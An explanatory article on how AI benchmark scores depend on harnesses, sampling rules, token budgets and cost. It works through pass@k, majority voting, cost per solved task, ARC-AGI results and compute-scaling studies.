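# Measures that show how an AI benchmark score was achieved

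## What a benchmark score records and what it leaves out

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark only once a community of researchers adopts them as a shared way to compare methods and treats them as representing some task or ability. The metric combines the successes and failures on individual answers into one number.

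A benchmark score is usually accuracy, the share of tasks a system answers correctly. A system that solves 80 of 100 tasks has an accuracy of 80%, and people normally report this single figure as its headline score.

Raji and colleagues trace the format to speech recognition and machine translation in the 1980s, when researchers at IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA promoted the "common task framework". Competitors received the same public training data, worked on the same prediction task and sent their entries to a referee for scoring. They could build their entries however they chose, so a score from such a contest carries almost no information about method. That information is hardly needed to choose the better speech recogniser, but it matters more with present-day language models because a single model can produce many different scores.

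### A score belongs to a test run

To test a language model, evaluators use software that gives it each task, records what it writes, provides any tools it may use and extracts the final answer from its text. They call this software the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text about a word or part of a word long. Whoever runs the test decides how many tokens the model may write before it must answer, how many attempts it gets and what counts as correct. Changing the harness or any of these settings can change the score, even if the model stays the same.

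A token limit can make a model fail a problem it could have solved. If a model needs 3,000 tokens of working for a hard problem and the evaluator allows 2,000, the model stops mid-calculation and scores zero. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a guide to evaluating and running such models, treats this as the most direct way for a test setup to distort a result. The scoring rule can also distort a result. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, gives no points on one multiple-choice science test unless the reply has the form "Answer:" followed by a letter. A model that ignores the format can score below the 25% that blind guessing would earn.

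ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* illustrates how many decisions affect one published score. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI family of puzzle benchmarks, writes a configuration file for each model with the model's name, reasoning level (how much the model works before answering) and token limit. It caps spending at $10,000 per run and publishes the result of a single run, not an average. Code execution and web search are off unless the file states otherwise. The harness alone can change the score substantially. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize published best scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model with two different harnesses.

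A benchmark score describes a whole run, which includes a model, a harness, a compute budget, a number of attempts and a scoring rule. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls a leaderboard number a property of the measurement protocol as much as of the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* says every result should state the token budget, the prompt, the rule for extracting answers, the settings for generating text, the exact version of the model and the statistical uncertainty. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, says results should also name the company that serves the model. Providers sometimes run the same model with a shorter memory or with compressed weights (the numbers a model learns in training),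 which can reduce its abilities.

### One set of answers, several scores

Language models generally pick each token with some randomness, so the same question can bring a different answer each time. That leaves the evaluator to decide how to turn several attempts into one result. Suppose a model attempts four arithmetic problems five times each:

| Problem | Correct answer | Five attempts | Right attempts |
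| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 5 |
| B | 7 | 7, 9, 7, 7, 4 | 3 |
| C | 30 | 15, 30, 15, 15, 30 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 3, 8, 5, 3, 6 | 1 |

Eleven of the 20 attempts are right, so pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, is 55%. Pass@k is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves.

One could measure pass@2 by looking at two attempts per problem, but the result would depend heavily on which two. The first and second attempts contain a right answer to all four problems (100%), while the third and fourth contain one only for A and B (50%). Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, avoid this by making more attempts than they need and averaging over every possible choice of k. With n attempts at a task, c of them right, the estimate for that task is

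pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the pile are all wrong. For problem C there are ten possible pairs of attempts, and three of those pairs contain only wrong answers, which gives 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The same sum gives 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.4 for D. The average is 0.75, so pass@2 is 75%. (A tempting shortcut is to take each problem's success rate p and compute 1 − (1 − p)^k. Here it gives 71%, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.)

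A majority vote scores the same attempts differently. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) have a model solve a problem many times, then keep the most frequent final answer, regardless of the working. They reason that correct lines of thought tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to different ones. That holds for problem B. On problem C, the model makes the same mistake in three of five attempts, so the vote selects the wrong answer. The vote also gets problem D wrong, so it scores 50%, slightly worse than the average single attempt.

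These 20 answers therefore support a score of 50%, 55% or 75%, or 100% if the evaluator reports pass@5, and all four figures are correct. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that can recognise a correct answer pick the best of k attempts. A programmer with a good set of automatic tests has something close to that oracle. For someone who has no way of checking the answers to a hard question, a high pass@5 means only that a correct answer is probably among the five attempts. Voting needs no oracle, but it does need answers that a program can match with one another, such as numbers.

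### Performance and competence

A pupil who memorises the answer sheet the night before an arithmetic test can score full marks, but would be lost if the teacher changed the numbers. Cognitive scientists would call this perfect performance without competence. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to benchmarks, where performance is what a system visibly does, such as its score, and competence is the general ability the test is meant to measure.

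Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, want to define competence without depending on human notions of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Their example of performance without competence is a giant lookup table of memorised sums, which cannot answer any sum it does not contain. A model that adds by a method no human uses would still be competent at addition, provided the method works on new sums.

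Millière and Rathkopf also stress that a score can understate ability as well as overstate it, and complain that AI researchers mostly look at only one of these errors. A model may have an ability but score low because the token limit is too tight or the task also requires an unrelated skill. Human scores have the same weakness. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of how people do on ARC puzzles, warns that its averages describe online workers at a particular rate of pay, and that different incentives, more time pressure or a broader sample might change them. Whether anyone can solve a given puzzle at all is a separate question, and the answer probably depends less on these conditions.

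### The ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test whether a system can work out an unfamiliar rule from very few examples. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format that the first two versions share. A task typically shows two to five demonstration pairs, each an input grid and an output grid of coloured cells. One unstated rule turns every input into its output; a simple rule would be "objects fall down". The test-taker then sees a new input grid, or occasionally more than one, and has to produce the output. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. People see them as pictures, while models usually receive rows of digits, with each digit standing for a colour.

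A single wrong cell fails the task. The test-taker gets two attempts because ARC Prize (2025) wanted to allow for ambiguous tasks and mistakes in the puzzles, so scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are normally pass@2 figures. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1 but makes the rules harder, often by having several of them interact.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark resembles a video game. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and takes one action per turn, which can be a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. Each game, which the designers call an environment, has several levels, and later levels require what the player learned on earlier ones.

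ARC-AGI-3 scores a system on how few actions it takes to finish each level, not just on whether it finishes. The score for a finished level is a human baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, squared. The baseline comes from a middle-ranked result among people who finished that level. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels carry more weight, and a cap limits the credit for using fewer actions than the baseline. A score of 50% could come from a system that finishes every level with about 41% more actions than the baseline, or from one that matches the baseline on levels carrying half the weight and never finishes the rest. Reasoning between turns does not count as an action, so a system can use as many reasoning tokens as its budget allows without lowering its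 score.

Each version comes in public and hidden parts:

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training tasks, 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training tasks, 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 environments | 55 environments | 55 environments |

Anyone can download the public tasks and train on them. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models, which means sending the tasks to other companies' computers. The set is called "semi-private" because this exposure creates a risk of leakage, according to *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition. ARC Prize requires the companies to keep none of the data but concedes that some may leak over time. The private set is for competitions, and only a few trusted parties have access to it.

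Even a hidden test set becomes less reliable with reuse, because each score gives entrants a small clue about what works on its tasks. Chollet and colleagues estimate that four competitions on the same 100 private tasks gave entrants about 10,000 scores. Scores from different sets may also not be comparable, since the sets can differ in difficulty. The public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 are easier than the hidden ones, while those of ARC-AGI-2 are closely matched. The foundation's documents conflict on ARC-AGI-3. The paper describes the public environments as easier, while the later testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private set.

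### Three systems that each solve 80 of 100 tasks

Imagine a benchmark of 100 hidden ARC-style puzzles that accepts one answer per puzzle, and three systems that each get 80 right.

- **Single** makes one cheap attempt at each puzzle, with about 5,000 tokens of working.
- **Vote** makes 50 attempts of that length and submits the most common grid. One attempt by its model, taken alone, would solve 55 puzzles on average.
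- **Train** adjusts its model's weights on the demonstration pairs of each puzzle, then answers once. It never sees the test output, so this is not cheating.

A leaderboard that lists only accuracy shows a three-way tie and omits the resources each system used to reach its 80 solutions. Vote writes 250,000 tokens per puzzle, fifty times as many as Single, and Train uses computing for weight updates, which a count of written tokens would miss. Cost per solved task combines these expenses into one figure. A score curve adds results at other budgets. Vote drops to about 55 with only one attempt, and Single might or might not improve with a higher token limit.

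A benchmark score also doesn't show how much each component contributed. An evaluator can measure how much of each system's score depends on its harness by running an ablation, which means removing or replacing one part and testing again. For Train, the most informative comparison is with the same model with its weights frozen. If the score falls sharply, the next step is to test whether what the model learned on one puzzle helps it on another.

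Other measures concern the answers themselves. Tests of compositional generalisation show whether a system that can make objects fall, and can recolour the largest object, can also solve a puzzle that requires both. The three systems did not necessarily miss the same 20 puzzles, since two systems at 80% may have as few as 60 solved puzzles in common. Error consistency measures how far their successes and failures coincide beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. Reliability is whether each system would solve the same 80 puzzles again tomorrow, or with the colours swapped.

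Finally, an evaluator can ask how many of the 80 correct grids came from the rule the puzzle's designer intended, and how many came from an accidental pattern in the demonstrations or from puzzles in the model's training data. Researchers disagree about how much this matters if the answer is correct.

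## Cost and compute per solved task

Cost per task is the amount a system spends on a benchmark divided by the number of tasks in it. Cost per solved task is the same amount divided by the number of tasks the system solved, so it includes the money spent on tasks the system failed. It equals cost per task divided by accuracy.

Suppose two systems each solve 80 of 100 tasks. The first costs $0.50 per task, which is $50 in total and $0.625 per solved task. The second costs $40 per task, which is $4,000 in total and $50 per solved task. Their accuracy is the same, but the second costs 80 times as much.

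### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define a related measure for a single problem. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, then

cost-of-pass = C / R

The formula works because a model that succeeds with probability R needs 1/R attempts on average to get its first correct answer, provided the attempts are independent. If each attempt costs $0.10 and a quarter of them succeed, the cost-of-pass is $0.40. If the model never succeeds, the cost-of-pass is infinite.

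The average cost-of-pass over a whole benchmark can differ from the cost per solved task. In the earlier example, a model solved arithmetic problems A to D in 5, 3, 2 and 1 of five attempts. If each attempt costs $0.10, one attempt at each problem costs $0.40 in total and solves 2.2 problems on average, or about $0.18 per solved problem. The four costs-of-pass are $0.10, $0.17, $0.25 and $0.50, which average about $0.25. This average is higher because it includes the full expected cost of solving problem D, which a single attempt usually fails to solve.

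A single unsolvable problem would make that average infinite. Erol and colleagues avoid this by including a human expert as an alternative to the models. They estimate the expert's fee and assume the expert's answers are nearly always right. For each problem, they take the cost of the best model or the expert, whichever is lower, and call the result the frontier cost-of-pass.

The evaluation covered ten models from 2024 and early 2025. On two-digit addition, a correct answer cost $0.000048 with a small model (Llama-3.1-8B) and the expert as backup, compared with $0.019 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model with a much higher price per token. On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, a correct answer cost $15.33 with the small model and $2.85 with o1, presumably because the small model left most of the problems to the expert.

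Majority voting with three or four votes did not lower the frontier cost-of-pass on any of the six question sets. Three votes triple the cost, so the success rate would also have to triple to break even, which is impossible if the model is already right more than a third of the time. Asking the model to estimate how many tokens a problem needs and then stay within that budget did help, cutting the cost by two thirds on a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

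### Buying accuracy with retries

Suppose a system solves any given task on 20% of attempts, at $0.10 per attempt, and a checker recognises correct answers. The chance that eight attempts all fail is 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so allowing up to eight attempts raises the score from 20% to about 83% without any change to the model.

Cost per solved task exposes this. If the system stops at its first success, it makes 4.2 attempts per task on average and spends $0.42. Dividing by 0.83 gives $0.50 per solved task, the same as with one attempt. (If it wastefully makes all eight attempts every time, the figure is $0.96.)

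The 83% depends on every task having the same 20% chance. Suppose the model always solves 20 of the 100 tasks and never solves the other 80. Retrying then adds nothing to the score, and the cost per solved task goes up from $0.50 to $3.30.

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) argue that retries had misled researchers about AI agents, systems in which a language model takes a series of steps towards a goal, often with tools. They re-ran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents tested their code on examples and, when it failed, used elaborate methods to debug it or reflect on the mistake. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with much simpler strategies. One called the model again after a failure, up to five times. Another, "warming", also gradually increased the randomness of the output. A third started with a cheap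 model and moved to more expensive ones.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Two agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Without the simple strategies for comparison, a reader would naturally attribute the agents' accuracy to debugging and reflection, even though plain retrying could match it. Kapoor and colleagues do not settle whether the elaborate methods help on harder programming tasks.

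Spending has no obvious limit, because more attempts can keep raising a score. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, scored close to 0% with no retries, over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Without an automatic checker, scores can stop rising much sooner. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, cites research in which majority voting, which picks the most common answer, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

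Kapoor and colleagues propose plotting accuracy against cost. A system is on the plot's "Pareto frontier" if no other system is both cheaper and more accurate. The other systems are poor value, at least on that benchmark. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) plotted results for nine agent benchmarks this way and found that, on average, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. *DeltaSelect* (2026), which describes a cheaper way to test changes to coding agents, credits Kapoor and colleagues for the idea of comparing accuracy with cost and reports score and cost for every evaluation.

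Plotting score against cost is also safer than reporting a single ratio. ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition reported systems that scored 24%, 37.6% and 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.20, $2.20 and $30 per task. Their costs per solved task are $0.83, $5.85 and $56, so ranking by that number would put the least accurate system first. A system that solves the easy tasks cheaply and stops early on the rest does very well on this measure, even though it is no use to someone who needs the hard tasks solved.

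### The o3-preview result

ARC Prize limited spending before it regularly included cost in its results. Its 2024 post *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* set the limit at $10,000 per entry and warned that, with unlimited computing, a program could solve ARC puzzles by trying combinations of grid operations until something worked.

In December 2024 ARC Prize tested an unreleased OpenAI reasoning model, o3-preview, on the 100 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI asked for two settings, which differed in how many samples (separate attempts) the system made at each task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) published the scores and token counts. The costs below multiply those token counts by the three prices that ARC Prize used at different times:

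| | Low compute | High compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Samples per task | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per task | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per task at about $60 per million tokens (December 2024) | $20 | $3,400 |
| Cost per task at about $600 (March 2025) | $200 | $34,000 |
| Cost per task at $80 (December 2025) | $27 | $4,560 |

Cost estimates for o3 changed even though the token counts did not. OpenAI had not set a price for the model, so ARC Prize later used the prices of other OpenAI models, o1-pro in March 2025 and o3-pro in December 2025. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (2024) recorded the original figure of $6,677 for the low-compute run on 400 public tasks, based on a price of $60 per million tokens. OpenAI had not then disclosed the cost of the high-compute run. Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 costs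 way way more than you think* (2025) covered the rise in that run's estimated cost from about $3,000 to $30,000 per task. Anyone copying these numbers should check which token price was used. ARC Prize's page still lists the low-compute run on the public set at $167 per task, which is based on the o1-pro price. At $80 per million tokens, it would be $22.

At the December 2025 price, the low-compute run cost about $35 per solved task and the high-compute run about $5,200. Raising the score from 75.7% to 87.5% cost an extra $453,000 for about 12 more solved tasks, or roughly $38,000 each, so the high-compute average understates the cost of those additional solutions.

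ARC Prize responded by requiring reported results to include efficiency, with cost as a first approximation. The low-compute run took first place on the public leaderboard because it met the $10,000 limit. At the o1-pro price, it would have cost about $20,000 and exceeded the limit. The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different one. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*.

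By mid-2025, ARC Prize had taken a firmer position, writing in *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* that "Naked accuracy scores are marketing, not science". It also included cost in the rules of that year's competition, announcing that the grand prize required a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $2.50 per task.

The leaderboard now plots score against cost per task, with a line connecting each model's results at different reasoning levels. On ARC-AGI-1, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, ranged from 88.0% at $0.67 per task to 92.5% at $2.33, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Cost matters more on this benchmark now that the best systems have nearly the same accuracy. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed ten entries tied at 98.5%.

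ARC Prize's spending limit appears to conflict with results it has published. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, and the testing policy forbids more expensive runs on semi-private tasks. Yet ARC Prize published semi-private results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from runs that cost between $17,332 and $49,791.

### Dollars, tokens and other units

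"Cost" can mean several things:

| Unit | What it counts | What it can hide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dollars | What a customer pays | The provider's profit margin and later price changes |
| Tokens | Text the model reads and writes | The size of the model, and so the computing behind each token |
| Arithmetic operations | Calculations the chips perform | Differences in the price and speed of chips |
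| Time | How long the user waits | Work that many chips do in parallel |
| Actions | Moves in an environment such as a game | All the reasoning between moves |

Token counts and dollar costs can rank the same systems differently. A system that uses 20,000 tokens per task at $10 per million tokens costs $0.20 per task. One that uses 100,000 tokens at $1 per million uses five times as many tokens but costs half as much, $0.10. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found such a difference for Claude Opus 4.1, which was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one.

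Caching complicates the comparison further. An agent usually sends the whole history of its work back to the model at every step, and many providers charge less for text their computers have recently processed. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and adds 5,000 tokens at each. The model reads 1.05 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. At $2 per million tokens, this costs $2.10, or $0.39 if the provider discounts repeated text by 90%. Another agent whose model reads 400,000 tokens without any repeats costs $0.80 either way, so it is cheaper than the first agent only if there is no discount.

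A benchmark can build in savings of this kind that users won't get. Kapoor and colleagues use the example of NovelQA, which gives a model a novel and asks all the questions about it at once. Real users ask one question at a time, so the model may have to process the whole book again for each one. Kapoor and colleagues found that a system that looks up relevant passages costs half as much as one that reads the full novel on NovelQA, but less than a twentieth as much when users ask their questions separately.

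Price changes don't affect operation counts, but those counts don't show what a system will cost a buyer. The AI company Mistral compared its models with competitors by the number of parameters each uses per token, which roughly tracks the operations needed. Its Mixtral 8x7B was about equal to Llama 2 13B by that measure, but Kapoor and colleagues found that Mixtral cost twice as much at the one provider they checked.

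The high-compute o3-preview run used 172 times as much compute as the low-compute run but took only about 11 times as long per task, which suggests that many samples ran in parallel.

On ARC-AGI-3, which scores actions, efficiency depends especially heavily on the unit used to measure it. GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting, in the harness that preserves its reasoning between turns, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That run cost about $315 per environment, far more than ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed. ARC Prize considers energy a closer comparison with AI than wages, and put the cost of the electricity equivalent of a tester's brain activity at 0.067 cents per game. But Astra's cost is a retail price that also has to cover chips and staff, so comparing it with the cost of electricity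 alone isn't fair either.

Kapoor and colleagues recommend dollar costs for people choosing a product and compute for researchers comparing methods, because a scientific result shouldn't change when a company cuts its prices. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices, which outsiders can check.

### High cost and brute-force search

The o3-preview results are only weak evidence that the system found its answers by brute force, meaning that it tried candidates more or less blindly until one worked. It scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle, and increasing that to 1,024, about 170 times as many, added 12 points. Blind guessing wouldn't get anywhere near 75.7% in six tries, since every cell of the grid has to be right.

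Each sample ran to about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so a lot of searching could still have happened within a sample. François Chollet, who wrote ARC Prize's analysis, guessed that o3 searched there through possible chains of reasoning while another model evaluated which were promising, but he made clear that this was speculation. Guided search like this can also be expensive, so a high cost alone doesn't show that a model searched blindly.

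Chollet also argued that GPT-4 could not have achieved these results with any amount of extra computing. He is probably right about the final score, but extra computing did help older models a great deal. On the 2024 public leaderboard, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 5% on semi-private tasks by itself. The engineer Ryan Greenblatt had the same model write and refine many small programs for each puzzle, submitted the most promising, and reached 43%.

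A low cost doesn't rule out brute force. Chollet notes that simple enumeration had reached up to 50% on ARC years earlier, and ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that solving the benchmark this way wouldn't be very expensive for someone with a data centre.

A model can cost more to run at a lower reasoning effort. In ARC Prize's standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning effort set to "none" and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort. One likely reason is that a model that works out the rules early needs fewer turns, and every turn costs money. Poetiq, a startup that builds reasoning software around other companies' models, gave a similar explanation for its ARC-AGI-2 results. It said the higher effort setting was probably cheaper per task because the model reached correct answers faster, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless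 AI optimization* (2025).

Looking at what the system did is more informative. On ARC-AGI-3, a system that explores blindly takes many actions, whatever the price of tokens. On the older grid puzzles, an evaluator can check how often a single sample is right and how the system chooses among samples.

### Objections to counting cost

Prices fall so quickly that a dollar figure can be out of date within months. Erol and colleagues fitted a decay curve to the frontier cost-of-pass between May 2024 and February 2025. The part of the cost that was falling halved every 2.6 months on one set of competition mathematics problems and every 7.1 months on AIME 2024. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the number of input and output tokens alongside the dollar figure, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices. The o3-preview revisions show that this works, although only for the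 same model. However, METR cites research which found that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls dramatically while the cost of top performance keeps rising.

Cost per task normally leaves out training as well. ARC Prize's rules don't limit what entrants, or the companies whose models they use, spend on training. A developer could therefore spend heavily on training a model for ARC-style puzzles and still report a cost of a few cents per task.

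Leaving out training costs matters less the more the model is used. A $10 million training run adds a tenth of a cent per task if the model goes on to do ten billion tasks, but $100,000 per task if it does only the 100 on the test. Kapoor and colleagues make the same distinction between fixed and variable costs. They spent extra money once to find a shorter prompt for a question-answering agent, and the savings covered that expense after about 1,350 questions. A buyer who pays by the token can reasonably ignore training costs, because the price already includes whatever the provider wants to recover. But leaving out training costs can reverse a conclusion about how efficiently a system learns, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence.

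Some reported costs for small systems cover everything, including training. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the developer mvakde, describes a model trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks for less than half a cent per solved task, including training.

Other omissions are easier to fix. METR says that spending should include the cost of any experiments an agent runs, and it describes an evaluation that counts expert review and human repairs as well as the cost of running the model. Without an automatic checker, expert review can easily cost more than the tokens.

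The last objection is that an expensive solution is still a solution. A mathematical conjecture needs to be settled only once, so the price of a correct proof hardly matters if people have failed to find one for decades. For such problems, it is more useful to know whether a system can succeed at any affordable budget. ARC puzzles are different because people can already solve them. When ARC Prize tested o3-preview, it put the price of a human solution at about $5, so even the model's low-compute setting cost more than paying a person.

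Still, a result that is too expensive to use can show what will soon be affordable. The 87.5% score cost $4,560 per task in 2024, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% in 2026 for $0.67 per task, nearly 7,000 times less. Some of that drop may come from newer models having trained on more ARC-style puzzles, which cost figures don't measure.

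## How the score changes with the compute budget

A score curve gives a system's score s(x) for each budget x, which can be an amount of money, tokens or time. The lines on ARC Prize's leaderboard are rough score curves. METR's note on metrics of model ability (July 2026) describes the figures an evaluator can read off such curves.

Suppose an evaluator tests two systems on the same benchmark at four budgets:

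| Tokens per task | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 40% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 million | 60% | 50% |
| 10 million | 60% | 70% |

On a graph with a logarithmic token axis, A's curve starts high and flattens. B's starts far lower, rises in a straight line and crosses A's at about 3 million tokens. An evaluator would therefore find A ahead by 25 points with a budget of 100,000 tokens, but B ahead by 10 with a budget of 10 million.

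The usual benchmark result is the score at one fixed compute budget, which is a single row of this table. The plateau score is the score at which more compute stops helping much. A plateaus at 60%, but B has no plateau in the tested range, so its 70% is only its score at the largest budget tested.

Compute at a fixed score is the smallest budget that reaches a chosen target. If the curves are straight between the measured points, A needs about 46,000 tokens to reach 50%, and B needs a million. To reach 65%, B needs about 5.6 million tokens, while A can't reach it at any budget. Cost-of-pass is a closely related measure.

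Returns to expenditure describe how steep the curve is. B gains 20 points from each tenfold increase in tokens, while A gains 15, then 5, then nothing. If the score follows a power law, the evaluator can instead report an elasticity, the percentage change in score for a 1% change in spending. METR thinks a plain score is fine when the curve is nearly flat at any reasonable budget, but not when it is still rising.

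### Measuring a curve

An evaluator can run a system separately at each budget, or run it once to the largest budget and record when each success came. The single run uses much less compute, because a run to 10 million tokens also gives a result for every smaller budget. But METR points out that the two methods agree only if the system works the same way whatever budget it is given. An agent told it has 100,000 tokens might skip some checks and answer early, so cutting off a longer run at 100,000 tokens could understate what it can do with that budget. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is.

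Curves that record the best result so far can't go down, so a lucky result raises them permanently. *Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) describes agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. Training times vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries enough changes will eventually record a fast time by chance. The curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 showed steady progress, but when METR timed the models' final programs again, neither was faster than the program the agents had started from.

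The same experiment compared agents with people. METR estimated, very roughly, that each 1% improvement costs $2,500 in human labour. The better agents' improvements cost less than that at first, but more as further improvements became rarer. In preliminary runs that continued past $10,000, the agent and human curves crossed at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. On two earlier research benchmarks, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents also did better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones.

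### Twelve models with very large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured score curves for 12 models on seven benchmarks. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The main experiment used three generations of models from each of two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. All six came out between May 2025 and March 2026. Each attempted five benchmarks:

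- TerminalBench, which consists of jobs on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which asks for changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- HealthBench, which tests responses to medical conversations (the study used its hard subset)
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert questions from many subjects

The team added AISI's existing results for two cybersecurity tests. One has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Ten models attempted these with a cap of 50 million tokens per run. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Five models attempted it with up to 100 million tokens.

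In the main experiment, every model ran in the same simple harness. When the text in a model's working memory passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced the earlier part with a summary the model wrote, so the run could continue. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run. After each one, the harness prompted it to refine the answer or try a substantially different approach. To prevent endless loops, a second language model compared submissions and ended the run if three or more in a row amounted to the same answer.

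Each task had five runs under each of two feedback conditions. In the first, the model was told only that the harness had saved its answer. In the second, which McFadyen and colleagues call oracle feedback, the model was told whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer. The cybersecurity runs used a similar form of oracle feedback.

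In both conditions, a run received credit for its best answer. A model that submitted 15 and later changed its answer to 12 still got full marks if 15 was correct.

### Gains beyond the usual budget

McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the budget that published evaluations typically allow with the score at their own, larger cap. The ± figures give the spread around the average gain. The last column divides the gain by the number of tenfold steps between the two budgets, a calculation that the study does not include:

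| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
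| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The average gains are about 12 points, but the spread is nearly as large. The FrontierMath gain is especially uncertain because it was measured on 12 problems. Each problem is worth more than 8 points, so the average gain amounts to fewer than one and a half extra problems.

The remaining gain on TerminalBench looks very small because its cap was only 37% above the typical budget. Per tenfold increase in tokens, its gain is closer to FrontierMath's than to SWE-Bench Pro's. All six models were still improving at the cap, which the study defines as gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens.

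The "typical budget" for the two software benchmarks is also an estimate, because published evaluations limit time or turns instead of tokens. TerminalBench's time limits run from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours, with a median of 15 minutes, and the 7.3 million tokens correspond to the longest limit. Extra compute looks far more useful when the starting budget is lower. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. The small gains in the table are therefore measured from budgets that are already large.

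HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, with all six models' scores levelling off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the limits of their medical knowledge, that the grader may have stopped giving higher scores to better answers, that the harness may have been a poor fit, or that some combination of these may explain the plateau.

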